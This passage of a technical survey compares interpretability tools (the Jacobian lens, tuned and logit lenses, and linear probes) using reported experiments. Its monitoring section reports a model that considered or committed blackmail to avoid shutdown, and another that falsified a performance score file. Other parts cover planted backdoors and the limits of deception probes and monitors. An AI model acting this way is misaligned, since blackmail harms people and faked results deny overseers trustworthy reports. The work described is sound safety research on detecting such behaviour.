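The test's design affects what one can conclude from it. Because the intermediate step always differs from the output, a lens that predicts the output can't score well. Counting a success at any layer also favours a lens whose top words change from layer to layer. Across the 25 layers sampled, such a lens's top-ten lists could contain up to 250 different words, while a lens that repeats its forecast has far fewer chances to include the right one. The results are good evidence that the tuned lens is the wrong tool for finding intermediate steps, but weaker evidence that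 a given word from the Jacobian lens is a real step when nobody knows the steps in advance.

### Swapping one step for another

Causal tests provide a check that doesn't depend on counting words. Each lens assigns every word a direction in the hidden state, and for the Jacobian lens these directions are the rows of W_U J_l. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on two-step facts by removing the direction for the intermediate concept. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either other lens's direction.

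They also swapped one concept for another. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. They measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts. For example, amounts of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3. The rest of the state stayed the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

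On 50 two-step questions, swapping in a replacement chosen at random from the same category produced the matching answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions worked substantially less often in all three models.

The "spider" direction might work only because it contains a little of "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with direct swaps of the answer, starting at different depths. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number of legs. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Copying hidden states between runs showed that the model used these values at the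 depths where the lens displayed them.

These directions account for only a small part of the model's state. To find out how much that part matters, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of many concepts. They recorded the model's state after "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the closest match they could build from positive amounts of 16 of the Jacobian lens's directions, and the remainder. The first part contained 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

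The researchers asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and then name it. Swapping concepts along the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder. The smaller effect disappeared when they held the lens's directions fixed in later layers, so it had apparently passed through those directions.

The gap partly reflects how the experiment was set up. All the changes had the same size, although the first part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The result therefore shows that the lens finds unusually effective directions, but it doesn't show how the two parts compare at their normal strength. The task also requires the model to output a word, and the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

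The difference was smaller for unstated steps. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unstated step by averaging the model's states across differently worded prompts. Swapping the part of the vector that the lens captures changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The second figure fell to 6% when they held the lens's directions fixed.

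### What the lens misses

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to read what is there. The tuned lens doesn't settle this, because its advantage at those depths came from its constant term. From about layer 92, the readings shift to predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens becomes much like the logit lens. The researchers therefore chose about layers 38 to 92 as the useful range for this model, after looking at how the readings behaved.

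Within that range, about 25 of the lens's directions are active in a typical state. Together they explain at most 10% of the state's variance beyond what random directions would. Most of what a layer holds never appears in the list of words, though the swaps show that a large share of the variance needn't mean a large role in the computation.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries, and a concept with no common name may not show up at all. The list doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one fact or to several. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret the top words at some positions in the middle layers.

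Other experiments found computations that don't use the words in the list. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was never named in the text, and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. When they swapped Spanish for French in a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in every case, even when it had no effect on the task.

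The reverse also happened when the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared through the lens. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model evidently keeps track of line length in a form that this lens cannot read, so a layer may be computing something even when the lens shows nothing.

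### Tests on open models

Later in 2026, other groups tested the lens on models that anyone can download. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) applied it to Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they used five prompts that assumed or asserted something false. One was a question about how many people live in "London, capital of France". The model went along with the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts, and 18 of those 29 assumed it in a question about something else.

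In 25 of the 29 errors, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer among its top ten words at some layer between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. The logit lens did so in 21 of them. In the four cases where they differed, the true answer ranked eighth or ninth with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The counts also don't account for how often another plausible name reaches the top ten. For example, "Paris" might rank highly in any question that mentions France.

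The two lenses corrected the answer about equally often. An automatic check found that removing the direction of the false word brought back the true one in 13 of the 25 cases with the Jacobian lens and in 12 with the logit lens. Two people who read the Jacobian lens outputs accepted 11 as corrections, and accepted none when a random direction was removed instead. Davide and Collovà fitted their Jacobian lens on only 100 sequences, but in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on as few as 10 beat the other lenses, so the small sample may not explain the small gain.

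In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) registered their hypotheses before running their main tests. Their models first answered questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. When the model switched to the majority's answer, Ni and Zou checked how often the unstated concept, in this case Spain, was among a lens's top 100 tokens as the second answer began. As a baseline, they subtracted the figure for an unrelated concept of the same kind.

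| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | below 0.03 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from a further test in which the model had no access to its first answer, so it could not have derived "Spain" from "Madrid". The concept was still readable in all four models.

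The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens is less clear than it looks. For the larger Qwen model and for Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens had already done better on a separate set of questions. They chose the layers for Gemma without regard to the logit lens, so Gemma gives the fairest comparison. But when they compared ranks without the cut-off at 100, the logit lens placed the right concept above the unrelated one about as strongly as the Jacobian lens in the larger Qwen model, and slightly more strongly in Gemma. There, the Jacobian lens mainly moves the concept closer to the top. A list of 100 tokens is also long for a human to read, but in the smaller Qwen model, a cut-off at 10 would have left no layers that met their criteria.

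Adding the concept's direction to the state brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the concept was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. As in the looped networks, a concept that can be read from the state can't always be used to change the answer.

Another use is finding out what fine-tuning changed in a model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, such as a fixed reply that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, found the main directions of the difference at each layer, and translated these into words. A better method should rank a word that describes the backdoor higher.

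Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when all the layers were combined, because it raised the same irrelevant words in many of them. Using differences between hidden states instead of weights gave mixed results. The score requires knowing the right word beforehand, so it can compare lenses but not detect backdoors.

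A refined version, the J++ lens, did better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add very noisy slopes to the average. Their lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, it beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11.

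The improved lens is less independent of a target than the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit the weights on problems with known intermediate steps, so that the lens reads those steps out. If it then finds such steps in similar problems, that is partly because it was trained to. The backdoor results are stronger evidence for the lens, because the training problems had nothing to do with backdoors.

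### Use in monitoring

A lens that shows unstated steps could reveal plans a model does not write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 normally never blackmails the executive in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on treating the situation as staged.

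In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model was typing the false values. The model's actions already showed the misconduct, so the reading added evidence about how the model represented what it was doing.

Reading a state takes one matrix multiplication per layer, which is little enough computation to flag large numbers of transcripts for review. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that such monitoring is sufficient. A harmful habit reinforced often enough in training might bypass the lens's directions, as the line breaks did. The lens could also miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name.

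The Jacobian lens is one of several tools that turn hidden states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary prose and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used this tool in the audit of Opus 4.6 too. Unlike a list of words, the descriptions can express relations between concepts, but they take more computation to produce and may include claims with no basis in the state.

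Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Since such methods still need improving and evaluating, a word produced by one of them is best treated as a lead to check by other means.

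## How this compares with probing

Four years before the logit lens, Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers, which they called probes, to predict the true labels from every layer of trained networks. Researchers have since fitted probes for many properties that the network was not trained to predict, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. Probing therefore has a longer record of criticism than the lenses, and much of that criticism applies to both.

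### What rises with depth

Alain and Bengio's main test used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The probe's validation error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first residual block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. Training requires linearly separable classes only at the last layer, so the steady improvement at earlier layers is a by-product.

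Part of the fall in error may come from how they set up the probes. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel of a layer (one of the feature maps it computes) to a single number. The first blocks have 256 channels and the last have 2,048, so the later probes had more inputs. But the number of channels can't explain why the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

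The result may seem to conflict with the data processing inequality. Let I(X; Y) be the mutual information between X and Y, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. If X is the picture, Y is an early layer and Z is a later layer computed from Y, the inequality says that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A small example shows how a probe can still do better on Z than on Y. Suppose the input x is -2, -1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the label indicates whether x is -2 or 2. A linear probe on a single number can only set a threshold, and no threshold on x gets more than three of the four cases right. If a layer squares x, the result is 1 or 4, and a threshold of 2.5 is always right. Squaring removes the sign, which is one of the input's two bits of information, but makes the label easier for a linear probe to read.

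Probe readings can improve with depth even when the layers have learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights in every layer. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, and the biggest drop came at the first ReLU. Better readings at greater depth are therefore weak evidence of learning unless they are compared with readings from an untrained network of the same design.

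Probes can still reveal faults that don't show in the final output. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

### Probes and heads side by side

The table compares probes with the three kinds of head on four points.

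| | What it predicts | Was the network trained with it? | What it can learn for itself | What a failed reading means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in head | Usually the true label | Yes | Its own weights, learned together with the network's | Training did not produce a good prediction here |
| Final head (logit lens) | The network's possible outputs | Only at the last layer | Nothing | The information is missing, or the layer holds it in other coordinates |
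| Fitted head (tuned lens) | The network's own final prediction | No | An affine map | No affine map that the fitting found recovers the output |
| Probe | Any property that someone can label | No | A linear classifier or a small network | This kind of classifier can't find the property in this state |

The last two rows differ mainly in the target. To fit either a probe or a head, one minimises the average over the training examples of

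-Σ t(v) log q(v)

where q(v) is the predicted probability of answer v and t(v) is the target. For Alain and Bengio's probes, t is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. For the tuned lens, t is the model's own final distribution p. Its loss, the KL divergence of q from p, equals the sum above minus the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on the lens, so minimising one also minimises the other. A fitted head is therefore a probe whose target is the output. The tuned lens adds one restriction, since it has to pass through the model's own normalisation and output matrix. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) likewise treats linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens as members of one family.

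The choice of training target matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.3. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce those probabilities, while a label probe is trained to put all the probability on "Canberra". In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer picked the right answer on 73.9% of trials where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. A head that perfectly reproduced the model's output would have scored zero on those trials, because it would have given the same wrong answers. A head trained this way is therefore unsuited to testing whether a model holds an answer that it fails to give.

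A probe and the model's head can also disagree because they read the state along different directions. A probe learns its direction from the labels, while the head can use only the difference between its rows for the two possible answers, such as "is" and "are". *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked this disagreement during the training of Pythia models, using sentences whose verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. Early in training, the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model already separated singular from plural subjects, but the model's output didn't yet reflect the difference. Probes fitted to the prompt's tokens or to random numbers stayed near chance, so the information came from the hidden state.

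Heads from later in training also predict better from early states than the heads trained at the same step as those states. In the one-billion-parameter model, replacing the original head with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats on states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on states from step 512. The poor predictions in these cases were therefore partly due to the original heads.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

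A probe has its own weights, and with enough of them it can learn a task from almost any input that hasn't lost information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, the probe had to label every "dog" an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

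They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The table gives their results for ELMo, a 2018 language model, and for a version of it with untrained context layers.

| Probe and layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
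| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all of the random tags. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

The comparison between layers matters more for per-layer predictions. Probes for parts of speech are slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but clearly more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, so a probe there can rely on each word's usual tag, while a probe on layer 2 has to rely more on information the model has computed from context. They propose comparing probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to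 thermometers, as Alain and Bengio did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its own kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe. If that were true, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any hidden state, but in Hewitt and Liang's results the same linear probe got between 65% and 76% of the random tags right, depending on the layer. Selectivity evidently reflects how easy it is to identify words from a layer as well as how much the probe can memorise.

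The choice of control is important when evaluating a probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

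The same worry applies to the tuned lens, whose early predictions may depend on little more than the current token and what the lens has memorised about the words that follow it. One could measure this by assigning every token a random "next word" and fitting a lens to predict it. The better the lens did, the less one could learn about the model from its early predictions. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has no parameters to fit. A built-in head can also memorise, but at least it does so as part of the network.

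### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is available. One can test whether the network uses the property by removing it and seeing what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

They first fitted a linear probe for the property and then removed the directions it used from every hidden state. For a single direction w, this means replacing h with

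h - (w · h / w · w) w

which the old probe can no longer tell apart by that direction. They fitted a new probe to what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the cleaned states to the model's output layer and counted how often it still named the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

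The table gives BERT's results when the word it had to predict was visible in the input. Without any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
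| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can identify where phrases start and end far better than chance (about 59%), but removing that information did no harm. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by about four. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The first row is hard to interpret because BERT's states have only 768 coordinates, and removing any 738 of them does severe damage.

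The damage also varied by kind of word. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, and it began to guess "rotate" where it had guessed "and". Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

Elazar and colleagues made these removals after BERT's last layer, where only the output step remained to use the information. They also removed properties from earlier layers and ran the rest of the model. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had some effect. The last-layer result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, since the model may already have used them in earlier layers.

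These tests also separated the layers where a property is easiest to read from those where it matters most. With the word hidden, probes could read the coarse part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing this information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. With the word visible, probes could read it well at every layer, and removing it did the most harm at layer 11, a drop of 41 points. A curve of probe accuracy by depth would not show either pattern, nor would a curve of prediction accuracy, which also measures what can be read.

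Removal has its own weaknesses. It may also remove properties that correlate with the target. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can recover the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. If removal does little harm, the network may have recovered the property.

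### Where the right method is known

A simpler task makes it easier to check what the network needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings such as `([{}])`, in which every closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, and in the harder versions of the task their estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true count. Removing the directions the probes used did not change the models' accuracy in those versions.

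The models did need attention from each closing bracket to its partner. When Sharma and colleagues blocked this link in the second layer, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. But further tests, which changed the vectors that determine where attention goes, suggested that the apparently useless directions help the model find the partner. As with the phrase boundaries in BERT, the result depended on where in the computation the researchers intervened.

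Larger models show similar gaps between what can be decoded from them and what they use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave pretrained language models sequences in which each symbol depends on a hidden state that changes over time. Statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols were easy to decode from the models. But when good predictions required tracking the hidden state over a long context, causal tests suggested that the models did not rely on those statistics.

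Lenses and probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes experiments by Nadaf (2026) with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the output even though the logit lens, the tuned lens and a two-layer probe all failed to recover the answer from the state. That is a small share, but it means that a layer may still contain information when all three methods fail to find it.

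The objection about use applies to every method in the table above, and Sharma and colleagues raise it explicitly for the logit lens. Supporters of probing can reply that Alain and Bengio only claimed to measure how separable the classes are, and that a probe can still find candidates for a causal test with little compute. The same defence applies to per-layer predictions, as long as nobody presents them as a record of what the layers did. Some lenses also have causal evidence. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions that matter most to the tuned lens also matter to the model, and the Jacobian lens is built using average causal effects.

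### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the property in its training examples. Probes for truth are a well-known case. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes fail even on simple negations. For instance, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might learn to detect that two names belong together, and would then call "Paris is not in France" true.

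*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes the same problem for probes that detect deception, and calls it unacceptable for monitoring harmful conversations. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes estimated language learners' proficiency from their writing. The probes' scores dropped by 37.9% on new collections of texts, apparently because the probes had relied on the topic and language of their training texts. On the new texts, different models also had the best probes at different layers, with no regular pattern, so the curves couldn't show which model represented proficiency best.

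Changes to the model may hurt a probe's performance less than changes to the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and applied them to later models derived from these. The probes kept about the same AUC, although the direction they were meant to detect had rotated by up to 35 degrees. A probe 35 degrees off still picks up 82% of the signal along the new direction, which helps explain this result. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another.

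Lenses are less exposed to this problem. The logit lens has no training examples, so it can't pick up a misleading pattern from them. A tuned lens is trained, but on tens of millions of tokens of ordinary text with the model's own predictions as targets, rather than on a few hundred sentences written to illustrate a concept. It can still rely on correlations that hold in ordinary text but not elsewhere, so a lens that works well on web pages may need checking before someone uses it on other material, such as computer code.

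### Properties a model uses without naming

A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen. A lens ranks every word in the vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, but it can represent a property only through those words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

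The researchers used four categories: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 stimuli in each. For example, the model read a JavaScript function once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to imagine that the code was in Python. It also read a matching piece of real Python. The researchers measured how strongly the Jacobian lens showed words that name the property, such as "python". They also measured the property with a probe, made by subtracting the average state on examples without the property from the average on examples with it. Before using the probe, they removed the part of it that lies along the lens's directions.

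The instruction to imagine the property typically raised the lens score for the property's name by several standard deviations. It moved the probe by no more than about one standard deviation in any category, while real examples moved it by three to six. The model had apparently represented the word "python" without representing the JavaScript as Python code.

This half of the result is less striking than it looks, because the researchers had removed the lens's directions from the probe, which was therefore bound to miss much of what the lens picked up. The experiment shows that the rest of the state hardly changed along the direction that distinguishes real Python from JavaScript. An unmodified probe might well have responded to the instruction, and someone using it could have mistaken a thought about Python for actual Python code.

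The other half does not have this weakness. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Removing the lens's directions can't have caused the low ranking, since it affects the probe and not the lens. The state clearly distinguished past from present, but a person looking for the word "past" in the ranking would have missed it.

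A strong probe reading does not prove that the model used the tense, but another experiment in the paper suggests that the model does use such properties without naming them. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same short passage after one of two questions. One question was what word came next, and a correct answer had to fit some property of the text. The other was what that property was. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. The model answered "unacceptable" when asked for the word, and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten words at any point in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions.

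The pattern was the same for tense and for British spelling, where the model continued the passage with "colour". The text was identical under both questions, so the question alone determined whether the lens showed the property's name. In every case, the model's next word fit the property, whether or not the lens showed the name. These results don't establish that the model relied on the direction a probe would find. For tense, one could test this by removing the probe's direction and checking whether the model still continues in the past tense.

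A lens would miss such properties because each is spread across many words in its vocabulary. A past-tense story makes a model slightly more likely to write thousands of verbs, such as "was" and "walked", but hardly more likely to write the word "past". No single entry stands for the tense. Someone who suspected that tense mattered could add up the probabilities of all the past-tense verbs in a lens's reading, but they would then be building a probe.

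Predictions read from each layer reveal less about a network that has few possible answers. A classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 can predict "truck" at every layer, but it has no output for "wheel" or "photographed at night". It may depend on both features, but its predictions could show them only as changes in the probability of "truck". A probe could look for either feature directly if someone labelled the pictures for it.
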